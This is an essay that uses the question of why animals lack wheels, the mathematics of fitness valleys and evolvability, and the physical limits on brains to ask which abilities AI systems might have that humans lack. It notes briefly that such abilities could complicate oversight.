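# Cognitive abilities evolution could not reach, and what they mean for overseeing AI

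## Why has no animal evolved wheels?

Wheels carry nearly all human traffic on land, yet no known animal moves on them. Biologists have long found this odd, because living things have versions of so many other human devices, such as lenses, wings and sonar. In 1983 Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist at the University of Chicago, opened an article on the puzzle by calling it part of the "professional folklore" of biology, a question to which every biologist has a favourite set of answers. Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (2013) reprints the passage. Most answers are either that wheels would have helped animals but natural selection had no way of producing them, or that wheels would not have helped much.

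Which of these answers is right also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers make AI systems by a different process from the one that made brains, and out of different materials. If the human brain lacks some useful kinds of thinking for the same reason that animals (perhaps) lack wheels, an AI system might have them. The people checking that system would then be looking for abilities they had never seen in anyone.

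### Selection, training and oversight

Natural selection works on inherited differences. Some variants leave more surviving offspring than others, and over the generations those variants take over the population. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness. Selection spreads a change because it helps the animals that carry it now, regardless of what it might lead to later. Chance can also spread changes that make no difference, and occasionally harmful ones, but a long run of harmful changes in the right order is very unlikely.

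A common way to picture this is the fitness landscape, a map of every possible design in which similar designs are close together and height represents fitness. Selection moves populations uphill, so a population on top of a small hill stays there if every path to a nearby mountain first goes down. The low ground in between, made up of designs worse than the present one, is a fitness valley. The eye seems to have evolved without having to cross one. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* describes the usual sequence: a patch of light-sensitive cells, then a pit that gives some sense of direction, then a pit with a narrow opening that works like a pinhole camera, then fluid and a lens. Each stage gives better vision than the last, and biologists have estimated that the whole sequence could take as little as 400,000 years.

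A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gets its abilities from training rather than evolution. It is a neural network, a very long calculation whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability p to the one that did come next, its error is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. Gradient descent then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights at once by a small amount in the direction that reduces it. For a single weight w, the rule is new w = old w − η × (∂error/∂w), where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned.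 Developers usually then train the model further on tasks, shifting the weights towards whatever scored well. Like natural selection, gradient descent takes small steps, but a half-trained network does not have to survive and reproduce.

Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so people have to find out afterwards which abilities a system has. Oversight is the work of learning what an AI system can do and is doing, and of correcting or stopping it. The overseer may be a person, a team or another system that people trust. One method is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has a given ability, often a dangerous one such as breaking into computer networks. Another is to read the chain of thought, the text that a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. Much of this work relies on guesses about which abilities go together. An employer who finds that an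 applicant cannot add up a bill does not go on to test the applicant's calculus. This saves time at little risk because people have similar capability profiles (the patterns of what they do well and badly across many tasks), but an AI system's profile need not resemble a person's.

### The case that wheels are out of reach

A trait is out of reach if it would have been useful but natural selection could not build it. For the wheel, the first obstacle is the joint. A knee swings back and forth through a limited arc, but a wheel has to keep turning in the same direction indefinitely. Nothing can permanently tie it to the body, because any cord across the gap would wind up and eventually snap. John Lienhard called this a topological problem in *A Man with Wheels?*, a University of Houston broadcast about an essay by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He meant that the problem comes from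 how the parts connect, so changing their size or shape cannot remove it.

A muscle moves two parts by pulling on both, so it must be attached to both, which is impossible across a joint that spins freely. It could turn a wheel only through a crank or some other linkage. Blood vessels and nerves could not cross the joint either. *Counterfactual Question of the Day* reproduces Gould's version of the problem, in which human legs end in axles and the feet are wheels, and he asks how blood, nutrients and nerve impulses could get across. Diffusion could carry nutrients across, but only enough for a tiny part. Science Musings (1993) gives Gould's reasoning: nutrients enter through a part's surface and are used throughout its volume, but surface area grows with the square of length and volume with the cube, so a part ten times as long has a tenth as much surface for each unit of volume.

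Even if a body could contain a working wheel, natural selection would still have to reach it from a leg. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins made this argument in 1996. Live Science quotes him as saying that the wheel may be a solution in plain view that "lies the other side of a deep valley". A limb that has lost part of its attachment but can't yet spin works worse than an ordinary leg. Live Science also claims that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all, which is surely too strong, since a lumpy wheel still rolls, though badly. Dawkins's argument requires only that the first steps from a leg towards a wheel make the leg worse.

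### The case that wheels are not worth having

Jared Diamond, then a professor of physiology in Los Angeles, reviewed the question in *Nature* in April 1983. A Usenet user, alpines (1983), copied out much of the article that week in *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants*. Diamond began with figures suggesting that wheels save energy. A walking human uses 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, a human in a wheelchair 0.57, a swimming salmon 0.4, and a human on a bicycle 0.15, the lowest of any animal or vehicle he knew of. He also doubted that blood supply could be the whole obstacle, because animals grow claws, hair and scales, which contain no blood or nerves, and a wheel might be made of the same material.

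Following LaBarbera, he answered that animals are "better off without it". He imagined a rat with retractable roller skates on its paws. On soft ground the skates would sink. Rolling resistance, the energy a vehicle loses in deforming the ground and its own wheels, is five to eight times greater on medium to hard soil than on concrete, and ten to fifteen times greater on sand. A cyclist has only a fivefold advantage over a walker, so the added resistance could cancel much of that advantage, although rolling resistance accounts for only part of a cyclist's effort.

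Obstacles are a bigger problem for wheels. A wheel may be unable to climb a step higher than about 40% of its own height, so if the rat's wheels were a centimetre across, a twig thicker than about four millimetres might stop it. Small obstacles are far more common in nature than large ones, and Diamond thought this ruled out wheeled ants in most habitats. Wheels are also bad at the tight turns needed to get around stems and stones, so he expected the rat to keep its skates retracted most of the time wherever plants grow. Legs can also climb, dig, grasp and groom.

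Fish are a cleaner test, because open water has no obstacles like twigs. According to LaBarbera's figures, as reported by Science Musings, a ship's propeller turns about 60% of the power it receives into thrust, an aircraft propeller about 80%, and a flexible foil that beats to and fro, as a fish's tail does, up to 96%. Diamond put aircraft propellers at up to 90% and flexible foils at 96 to 98%, and added that large fish achieve this. He was puzzled that engineers had not built flexible foils.

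People have also given up wheels when something better was available. Carts and chariots were common across North Africa and the Middle East under Roman rule, then nearly disappeared for centuries as people switched to camels. Aramco World (1973) cites a price edict of the emperor Diocletian in which camel transport was about 20% cheaper than wagon transport. Gould noted that one boy could manage six camels, whereas a single cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen. The historian Richard Bulliet, who made cost central to his explanation, later admitted that cost alone could not explain why camels replaced carts when they did, since camels had not become dramatically more efficient in Roman times. A merchant's costs are also only a rough stand-in for an animal's fitness.

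*Motion Rectification for an Homeostasis-Enabling Wheel* (Afman, Mote and Feron, 2017) challenges the terrain explanation by pointing out that space agencies keep sending wheeled rovers to the Moon and Mars, which have no roads. The rovers show that wheels can be useful without paving. They are weaker evidence against LaBarbera's argument, which compared wheels with legs. Engineers have favoured wheels partly because legs are hard to design and control, whereas animals already have good legs and the nervous systems to run them.

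### Rotation in living things

Free rotation does exist in nature, mostly at sizes too small to see. About half of all known bacteria have at least one flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped tail with a rotary motor at its base. A flow of protons across the cell membrane powers the motor, and the tail can push a bacterium up to 60 times its own length each second. Evolution evidently could cross the fitness valley in this case. The motor may descend from a structure that bacteria used to inject toxins into other cells, in which case its parts were useful before any of them turned a tail. Archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms, also have rotary tails, apparently made from different older parts, so this design seems to have evolved at least twice.

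We can't tell from the bacterial flagellum whether larger animals lack rotating parts because they couldn't supply them with nutrients or because rotation would be less efficient. Both explanations predict spinning tails on bacteria and none on fish. Diffusion can feed a part as small as a flagellum, as Gould said. Water also behaves like thick syrup at that scale, which makes a rotating propeller more efficient than a flapping one. At the size of a fish, flapping is more efficient.

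ATP synthase is in some ways the more telling case, since its rotation doesn't depend on terrain or propulsion. This enzyme, present in every known organism, makes the molecule cells use to carry energy, and part of it spins as protons flow through. Biologists think it arose when two components, each already useful alone, became associated. If so, evolution avoided a fitness valley because it didn't have to pass through a useless, half-built rotor.

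Animals have one apparent rotating part of their own, the crystalline style, which sits in the gut of certain clams and snails. It is a rod of secreted glycoprotein (protein with sugars attached). Tiny beating hairs called cilia turn the rod, which winds in strings of mucus and releases digestive enzymes as it slowly dissolves. It is still unclear whether the rod turns continuously or in bursts. It needs no blood because it is not alive, and it needs no muscle because the cilia push on its surface without holding on to it. Two of the standard mechanical objections to the wheel can therefore be overcome, at least for a small rod under very little load.

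Scholtz (2008), in *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?*, imagined something similar on the outside of an animal. A ring of hair or horn could form around a stub of living tissue, and glands could then secrete a lubricant to free it. He did not think this too far-fetched, because an earthworm's skin already produces a ring of mucus around the body that then comes loose. He granted that such a wheel could only roll passively, though a tail might push the animal along.

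Even a wheel with blood vessels running into it is possible in theory. Afman and colleagues base their design on Dirac's belt trick, in which a strap with two full twists loses them when one end passes around the strap, without either end rotating. In their design, a jointed leg reaches the wheel from one side, and its inner shaft twists through a full turn, which rolls the wheel forward once. The leg then swings across to the wheel's other side and the shaft untwists, which also rolls the wheel forward. After two turns of the wheel, the leg is back where it began, with no twist left in the skin or vessels, and can repeat the cycle. They built a simple unpowered model from aluminium tube and a wooden wheel, with a bicycle inner tube for skin. The wheel needs a gap to let the leg through, so whether it counts as a wheel is debatable. They also accepted that every stage in its evolution from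 a leg would have to be useful to the animal, and they left that question to biologists. If their geometry is right, the topological argument doesn't prove that wheels are impossible, and Dawkins's valley has to explain why animals lack them.

Some animals benefit from rolling without having a freely rotating joint. *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean from the Pacific coast of Panama, curls into a hoop and rolls back to the sea when a wave strands it on hard sand. Dung beetles roll their food. Scholtz reports that this habit evolved several times independently and that several lineages later lost it. Ziebert and Kulić (2025) even argue, in *The Hidden Wheel-Within*, that animals have always had wheels. For them, the essential feature of a wheel is that it turns while its outline stays in place. A fruit-fly larva does this when it bends into half a doughnut and contracts the muscles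 around its body in sequence. Each cross-section turns about the curved midline while the overall shape hardly changes, and the larva rolls away. A falling cat does much the same to land on its feet. This definition is generous, because the original puzzle was about parts that turn freely against each other, and the larva has none. Still, these animals get some of the benefits of a wheel in a way that few engineers would have tried first.

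### What an engineer could add

On this evidence, the wheel is a weaker example of an unreachable design than its fame suggests. Fish and most animals that live among plants would be worse off with wheels. That leaves hard, smooth places, where Scholtz says a wheel might be useful but animals still have none. A fitness valley could explain why, but such places may also be too few, or whole-body rolling may be good enough there.

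The two explanations predict different results if an engineer could give an animal wheels. If evolution could not reach wheels, a rat fitted with well-made skates should immediately do better than other rats in its own field. If wheels were not worth having, the same rat should do worse until someone paves the field. People did eventually build paved roads, and an ability that was not worth having where a species evolved can be very useful in surroundings that someone builds for it. The absence of an ability is not enough to show which explanation applies.

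Human minds raise the same question. Some kinds of thinking may have been useful to our ancestors but impossible for selection to assemble, step by step, out of living cells. Others may have been possible to build but useless to hunter-gatherers. An AI system could in principle have either kind. Both would count as abilities with no human analogue, meaning things that no unaided person can do at any level of skill, as opposed to human tasks done better. To find the first kind, we would look at how the system is put together and from what. To find the second, we would look at what training rewards, since training can make an ability useful that was useless to our ancestors, much as paving a field makes wheels useful. If AI systems do have such abilities, it becomes urgent to know which methods of oversight work only on a mind whose strengths and weaknesses are like a person's.

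## What puts a trait out of reach of natural selection?

The two explanations for the missing wheel apply to any useful-looking trait that animals lack. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned them into a general test for human enhancements, meaning drugs, implants or genetic changes that would make healthy people better at something. Before trying one, they argue, we should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Selection has acted on the human body for a very long time, so if some small change would improve it without any drawback, our ancestors would probably have acquired it. Anyone who proposes an improvement and can't explain why it didn't evolve should suspect a hidden drawback.

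### Answers to the challenge

A trait can be out of reach because the tradeoffs have changed since our ancestors' time. Each degree of fever raises a person's energy use by about 13%, so a more active immune system could have been dangerous for people who were often short of food. It might suit people who have plenty. Another reason, which Bostrom and Sandberg call value discordance, is that selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and people want other things. They imagine a drug that makes its users more compassionate. Extra compassion may have harmed our ancestors, for instance when an enemy they had spared came back, but we might still want more of it.

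In both cases the trait would not have increased fitness overall, so its absence was not a failure of selection. The remaining answer, evolutionary restrictions, covers traits that selection could not reach. Bostrom and Sandberg divide them into fundamental inability, entrapment in a local optimum, and lag.

Fundamental inability comes mostly from the limits of biological materials. Cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes more than 6.1 electronvolts, about 20 times the energy that a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Teeth therefore have no diamond enamel, however useful it might be. For similar reasons, animals can't grow silicon chips in their brains. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that evolution must also have been unable to get the same effect by other means, and neurons may be able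 to do much of what a chip does. An ability is out of reach in this way only if no feasible arrangement of living cells would provide it.

A population is at a local optimum when any small change would lower its fitness, even though a larger change could raise it. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix. It can become fatally infected, and they think our ancestors would have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix gets infected more often, so a population that lost it gradually would have suffered more appendicitis along the way. Many biologists now think the appendix does something useful, which weakens the example.

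In two of their other examples, the obstacles are the rules of inheritance and the preferences of mates, rather than a half-built organ. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. Ideally, everyone would have exactly one copy, but when two such people have a child, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting two, so a population can't stay that way. Peafowl would probably do better as a species if males had a less burdensome way to show good health than the peacock's tail. But a male without the showy tail finds no mate, and a female who prefers plain males has sons that other females reject.

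Lag is the easiest restriction to calculate. Suppose a new variant makes up 0.01% of the gene copies at some site in a population and raises fitness by a fraction s. The ratio of new copies to old starts at 1 to 9,999, and selection multiplies it by about 1 + s each generation, so the two are equally common after roughly ln(9,999)/s generations. That is about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years for humans, if s is 0.1%, and 92 generations if s is 10%. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive gene, which helps only people with two copies, but the figures fit a gene that helps in a single copy. A recessive gene spreads far more slowly, because at first almost nobody has two copies. With s at 0.1%, it would need about ten million generations.

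Lag puts a trait out of reach only temporarily, when selection has not yet had time to spread it. Many populations have evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood within the past 5,000 to 10,000 years, while other populations have not. Human brains may well lack some improvements only because of lag.

### Crossing a fitness valley

A local optimum traps a population only if the population cannot cross the valley of lower fitness around it. Sometimes it can, and population geneticists have worked out roughly how long that takes. The smallest valley involves two mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (2019) suggests that such pairs might come from two amino acids that touch inside a protein, or from two paired letters in an RNA molecule. Changing one spoils the fit between them, and a matching change to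 the other restores it.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, analysed this for organisms that reproduce by copying themselves. Let N be the size of the population, u₁ and u₂ the chances per generation of the first and second mutation, and d the loss of fitness in the half-way form, which has only the first. About N·u₁ half-way mutants appear each generation. Selection works against their descendants, so each family dies out after a total of about 1/d individuals on average. Each of those individuals has a chance u₂ of acquiring the second mutation. Double mutants therefore appear at a rate of about

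N × u₁ × (1/d) × u₂ = N·u₁·u₂/d per generation.

Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each with a rate of 1 in 100 million, and having only the first makes an individual 1% less fit. In a population of 100,000, a new mutant with the first mutation appears about once every thousand generations. Its line averages about 100 individuals in total before dying out, so the chance that any of them gets the second mutation is about one in a million. The expected wait for a single double mutant is therefore about a billion generations, or 25 billion years at 25 years per generation, which is nearly twice the age of the universe. Even then, the double mutant's line will probably die out by chance before it can spread. Its chance of taking over is roughly equal to its fitness advantage, so an advantage of 1% makes the wait a hundred times longer.

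A third necessary mutation multiplies the rate by u₃/d₂, where u₃ is the chance of the third mutation and d₂ is the loss of fitness from having the first two without it. With the same numbers, that is another factor of one in a million, so the first triple mutant takes a million billion generations to appear. Population size matters just as much. A population of 10 billion, which bacteria easily reach, would produce the double mutant about every 10,000 generations. Narrow valleys are therefore a minor obstacle for bacteria but could be a permanent one for large, slow-breeding animals, including those with the biggest brains.

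These are waiting times for one particular pair of mutations. If any of a thousand different pairs would produce the trait, the wait is a thousand times shorter. Weissman and colleagues point out that biologists know very little about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature, so nobody can say how often populations face a valley with only one way across.

The wait is also much shorter if the half-way form is harmless. A mutation that neither helps nor hurts usually disappears within a few generations, but it has a chance of about 1/T of lasting T generations, and if it does, it will have spread to about T individuals. Over T generations this gives roughly T² opportunities for the second mutation. Nearly all crossings happen in these rare, long-lasting families, and the rate at which the population crosses becomes N·u₁·√(u₂·s). With the numbers above and an advantage of 1%, the wait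 falls from 100 billion generations to 100 million. In this example, even a slightly harmful half-way form makes almost no difference to the wait, provided its fitness disadvantage is well below 1 in 100,000.

Harmless intermediates help even more with wider fitness valleys. In a population of many millions, requiring a third mutation would make the crossing only about thirty times slower if the intermediates are harmless, but a million times slower if each one reduces fitness by 1%. Whether a design is out of reach therefore depends heavily on how harmful the half-built versions are, as well as on how many parts would have to change.

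### Recombination

Most animals reproduce sexually, so recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents, can bring together mutations from different families. If one parent carries the first mutation and the other carries the second, their child can inherit both. But when that child mates with an ordinary partner, the same reshuffling can separate the mutations again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that recombination can speed up the crossing when its rate between the two genes is lower than s, the advantage of having both mutations, and can slow the crossing when the rate is higher than s.

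In one of their simulations, with 100 million individuals and a very shallow valley, the best rate of recombination made the crossing about 20 times faster, while the highest rate made it about 200 times slower. Deep valleys take much longer to cross when recombination is frequent, because the logarithm of the waiting time is then roughly N·d²/s. For a population (N) of 100,000, a disadvantage (d) of 1% and an advantage (s) of 5%, that comes to 200, so the wait is around e²⁰⁰ generations and the crossing would effectively never happen. Two genes on different chromosomes recombine half the time, which is far above any plausible value of s, so the billion generations worked out earlier would be an underestimate for such a pair.

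Recombination is more useful when the population has already reached several lower peaks. Crona (2018), in *Recombination and peak jumping*, considers four genes, each with an old version (0) and a new one (1). The combinations 1100 and 0011 are local peaks, and 1111 is the highest peak. Selection can reach the local peaks step by step, but not 1111. If separate groups settle on different local peaks and then mix, mating can produce 1111 directly. Both parents are common, whereas the half-way forms in a simple valley are rare. Crona shows that 1111 should then spread as long as recombination is not too frequent. If 1111 is 10% fitter than its best rival, for example, a recombination rate below about 5% is low enough. She notes that variants of TEM, a family of bacterial enzymes that break down antibiotics, may fit this pattern, since doctors have found both double mutants and the quadruple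 mutant in patients but none of the triple mutants.

*Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026) reports that chance variation in the traits of genetically identical individuals can also speed up valley crossing. A trait on the other side of a valley may therefore be out of reach for one species but easy to reach for another with a larger population, a different mating system or a slightly less harmful intermediate.

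### Uphill paths that are too long

Selection can fail to reach a peak even when no valley blocks the way. In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev proved that on some fitness landscapes with a single peak, every starting point has an uphill path to it, but a population taking uphill steps will not arrive in any feasible time. The path can wind so much that the number of steps doubles each time a couple of genes are added, so with a few hundred genes the climb can take longer than life has existed. On some landscapes with many peaks, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such searches.

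A population on one of these landscapes keeps improving indefinitely but remains far from the peak. Kaznatcheev left open how common such landscapes are in nature, which a proof that they exist can't settle. But his result undermines the habit of assuming that we would already have a better brain design if an unbroken series of improvements connected it to the present one.

### Evolution as a form of learning

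In a different kind of landscape, there is no slope to follow. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed a way to study this by treating evolution as a restricted form of learning. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the definitions. An organism meets situations, each described by a list of n yes-or-no facts, and responds to each in one of two ways, written +1 and −1. An ideal function f gives the best response to every situation x, and another function, r, describes the organism's present behaviour. The organism's performance is the correlation between r and f, which is the average of f(x)·r(x) over the situations it meets. A right response counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so perfect behaviour scores 1, coin-flipping scores about 0, and being right three times out of four scores 0.5.

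Each generation, a mutation procedure produces a limited number of variants of the present behaviour, r, and each variant is scored on a limited sample of situations. If any variants beat r by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that scores about the same as r replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if some mutation procedure can reach nearly perfect performance on every function in the class, from any starting point, with high probability. The number of generations, variants and sampled situations must all stay feasible, which here means they grow no faster than some fixed power of n and of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining error.

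In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable functions are exactly those that a learner could work out from correlations alone. Such a learner proposes a function and receives its approximate correlation with the target, but never sees a situation together with its correct response. Selection uses only performance scores, which are correlations, so this learner can imitate the whole process and learn any evolvable function. To prove the converse, Feldman showed how to design mutations so that the survival of one variant over another answers the learner's query about a correlation.

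Sexual reproduction does not change this limit much. Reyzin describes a result by Varun Kanade in which recombination acts like a group of learners who query correlations in parallel and share the answers. They may finish sooner, but they get the same kind of information.

The form of the feedback matters. One of the simplest rules an organism could need is a conjunction, such as "respond only if A, B and C are all true". Feldman (2018), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that conjunctions are not evolvable across all possible mixes of situations if each response is simply right or wrong. They become evolvable if responses can be partial and the penalty grows with the square of the error. He thinks this is often closer to biology, since a cell can vary how much of a protein it makes, not just whether it makes it. That a small, realistic change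 to the scoring made a basic ability evolvable is a reason not to read too much into any single theorem of this kind.

### A problem with no partial credit

Parity stays out of reach under either kind of scoring. In one example, the input is a row of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, and the correct response depends on a hidden set of positions in the row. It is +1 if those positions contain an even number of 1s and −1 if they contain an odd number. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

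Suppose that the hidden selection has 50 positions and an organism has found 49 of them and no wrong ones. If all rows are equally likely, it still performs exactly at chance. Flipping the bit at the missing position in any row changes the correct response but not the organism's. The rows therefore form pairs, and the organism is right on one row of each pair and wrong on the other. The same argument works for any two different selections, so every wrong parity has zero correlation with the right one. An organism that is missing one position therefore performs no better than one whose selection is entirely wrong.

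A guess that is not a parity can correlate slightly with the target, but only for a few of the possible targets. A short proof by Balázs Szörényi, which Reyzin includes, implies that any guess has a correlation stronger than 1%, positive or negative, with at most about 20,000 of the 10³⁰ possible targets. A learner that can detect only correlations stronger than 1% would therefore need more than 10²⁵ guesses to cover every target.

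A learner who can see individual rows and their correct responses can easily find the hidden selection. Let cᵢ be 1 if position i is in the selection and 0 if not. Each example is then an equation in which the sum of cᵢ·xᵢ is even or odd. For example, take two rows that start 110 and 010 and have zeros everywhere else. If the first is odd, then c₁ + c₂ is odd. If the second is even, then c₂ is 0, so c₁ must be 1. With 100 independent examples, Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the whole selection in about a million elementary steps. Averaging the examples into one performance score destroys nearly all the information this method needs.

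Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated Valiant's process on rows of 5 to 50 bits, scoring each variant on 1,000 sampled rows per generation. As the theory predicts, some simple classes of rules evolved and parity did not. They also found that mutations with no immediate effect on performance were essential for escaping flat stretches of the landscape, much as harmless intermediates help a population cross a valley.

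Evolution can produce an animal that solves parity problems, since people solve them with pencil and paper. The theorem applies only to a parity function that has to evolve directly, with reproductive success as the only feedback. Once evolution has produced a brain that remembers individual events and reasons about them, that brain can learn things that selection could never have encoded in the genome. Small cases are also easy. If the function depends on only 3 of 100 positions, there are 161,700 possibilities, which is few enough for trial and error.

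It is also unclear whether any of our ancestors would have benefited from computing a large parity function. If none would have, parity is an example of something selection cannot find, but it is not "out of reach" as defined here, because the definition also requires that the trait would have been beneficial.

Noisy labels can also remove the advantage of seeing individual examples. Gaussian elimination combines equations, so a few wrong labels soon corrupt the answer. According to Reyzin, it is widely believed that no efficient method exists for learning parity when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. By contrast, anything a learner can work out efficiently from averages can still be learned from noisy labels. Survival in the wild is also noisy, because an animal that makes the right choice often dies anyway. A process that responds only to averages may therefore lose very little there.

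### Does gradient descent have the same limits?

For the most part, gradient descent does not seem able to learn everything that a reader of individual examples can. If it could, AI systems would have a clear formal advantage over evolution. Reyzin lists gradient descent and neural network training among the many methods that have a version using only statistical queries, which are requests for an average over the examples. Feldman's correlations are one kind of statistical query. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, notes that parity needs exponentially many statistical queries too.

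The reason is visible in the gradient itself. Suppose that a network's output on row x is h(x), that the correct response is f(x), and that the error is the average of (h(x) − f(x))². For a weight w, the slope of the error is

2 × average of h(x)·(∂h/∂w) − 2 × average of f(x)·(∂h/∂w).

Only the second term depends on the target, and it is the correlation between f and ∂h/∂w. If f is a parity of unknown positions among 100 bits, this correlation is typically about 10⁻¹⁵ of the size of ∂h/∂w. The network gets almost the same gradient whichever parity is correct. Training arithmetic is often accurate to only a few significant digits, so a difference that small is lost to rounding.

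In practice, however, developers compute each step from a small batch of examples rather than averaging over every possible row. The result differs from the true average by an amount that depends on which examples were in the batch, so information about individual examples gets into the weights. Reyzin therefore notes that this version, stochastic gradient descent, is not strictly a statistical query method, although a noisier variant is. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that gradient descent can learn anything an efficient learner with access to individual examples can, provided the arithmetic is precise enough for the size of the batch. If the arithmetic is too coarse, gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries. The first of these results relies on specially designed networks that in effect use gradient descent to run some other algorithm, so it is not evidence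 that an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, would discover Gaussian elimination.

So the formal difference between evolution and gradient descent is smaller than one might expect, but these theorems treat any two feasible amounts of effort as equivalent, which leaves out an enormous practical difference. Gradient descent on a network with a billion weights computes a billion slopes at every step, using only a few times the computation needed to run the network once. Selection can test a mutation only in a living organism, so a population would need something like a billion mutants to measure as many slopes. A function that is evolvable in Valiant's sense could still be far beyond what apes could reach in a few million generations.

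Gradient descent can get trapped as well, but developers can intervene. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that a human engineer can work backwards from a goal, which selection never does. Developers who want an ability that training doesn't find can start again from different weights, or add training tasks that reward a half-finished version. Rewarding partial progress can make parity much easier to learn. If the training examples also give the running answer after each position, the network only has to learn one small step at a time, and gradient descent has a slope to follow where the landscape was flat.

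Like people, a language model can also get around the problem by learning Gaussian elimination from textbooks, then applying it to a list of examples or writing a short program that does so. It can therefore solve large parities even though gradient descent struggles to learn them from labelled examples, and an overseer who knew only about that difficulty could underestimate the model.

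## Which limits shaped the human brain, and what abilities lie beyond them?

Brains run on food, grow from a genome and send their signals through living cells. These facts limit human thinking, and each limit leaves people without some ability. As with any missing trait, the ability may have been out of evolution's reach, it may not have been worth having, or there may not have been enough time for it to evolve. Biologists know the limits fairly well. They are less sure of the reasons for them, because nobody can test whether early humans with better memories would have had more descendants.

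### Energy and head size

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain takes two-thirds of a child's resting energy at about age five, and that children's bodies grow slowest at around the same age. Much of the brain's energy goes to spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons (nerve cells) signal. Sodium ions rush into the neuron during a spike, and pumping them out again takes energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that spikes use so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of the neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can be very active at the same time.

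With more energy, a person could have more neurons or use more of them at once. Larger brains can evolve, since a sperm whale's is about five times the size of ours, so food is the likelier obstacle. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated in 2012 that our ancestors would have had to eat for more than nine hours a day to support a human-sized brain on raw food. Extra brainpower doesn't always help an animal, either. Hoffman, in *adaptive cognitive tail*, cites research in which wild primates that did well on certain mental tests survived better, but also a study in which the bumblebees that learned fastest in the laboratory went on to bring home less food over their lives than slow learners did. A bigger or more active brain would therefore probably have brought our ancestors no net benefit, and few biologists doubt that energy is a large part of the reason.

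A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A human newborn's brain is about 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a chimpanzee. The traditional explanation is that women have to give birth early because a wider pelvis would make walking harder. According to *plenty of room above us*, an online essay about machine intelligence, the birth canal and the slow firing of neurons are among the accidents that determined the level of human intelligence. The essay gives no evidence for this, and the brain roughly triples in size after birth anyway. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues calculated in 2012 that a newborn with a brain as developed as a chimpanzee's would need a birth canal only about three centimetres wider, which they thought would not make walking less efficient. They argued that birth comes when the fetus starts to need more energy than its mother can supply.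 Biologists still disagree, but both explanations describe a trade-off, so a bigger head was not strictly out of evolution's reach.

### Signal speed and wiring

A neuron can fire at most a few hundred spikes per second. Each spike travels along an axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output, at no more than about 120 metres per second. Signals in a metal wire move at a large fraction of the speed of light, but an axon is slower because each stretch of its membrane has to let ions in before the next stretch can respond. A fatty insulation called myelin speeds up the spike by letting it skip between gaps in the insulation. Without myelin, speed rises only with the square root of the axon's width, so doubling the speed requires an axon four times as wide, with sixteen times the volume.

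*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book on machine intelligence, reports his estimates that computer components can work about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Anything a person does in under a second can involve only about a hundred neural steps in sequence, so the brain must do many things in parallel. Slow signals also limit its size. If a signal must cross the brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, even at a signal speed of 120 metres per second.

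A mind without this limit could carry out millions of steps per second, each depending on the one before. Biologists are confident that no brain that works by spikes could do this. They should perhaps be slightly less confident about living tissue in general, because cable bacteria conduct electrons along fibres up to several centimetres long, though no known animal has anything similar.

Axons also take up space. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a typical one connects directly to several thousand others, or roughly one in ten million. Mark Nelson and James Bower calculated in 1990 that a brain with a separate axon from every neuron to every other would have to be more than 20 kilometres across. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes how real brains save space by keeping most wiring local. A block of N neurons has C = k·Nᵖ connections to the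 rest of the brain, where k is the average number of connections per neuron and p is about 0.8. A block with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about six times as many outside connections.

Engineers call this pattern Rent's rule, and it holds in computer chips with about the same value of p. Chip designers therefore cannot connect every part of a large mind directly to every other part, and neither could evolution. But signals in a chip are so fast that many parts can take turns using the same wire, which makes the shortage of space matter less.

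### Working memory

Working memory holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. In an article that *Artificial Stupidity* cites, George Miller put its capacity at seven items, give or take two. Many later estimates are closer to four. An item can be anything familiar enough to recall as a unit, so a chess master can remember a cluster of pieces as one item.

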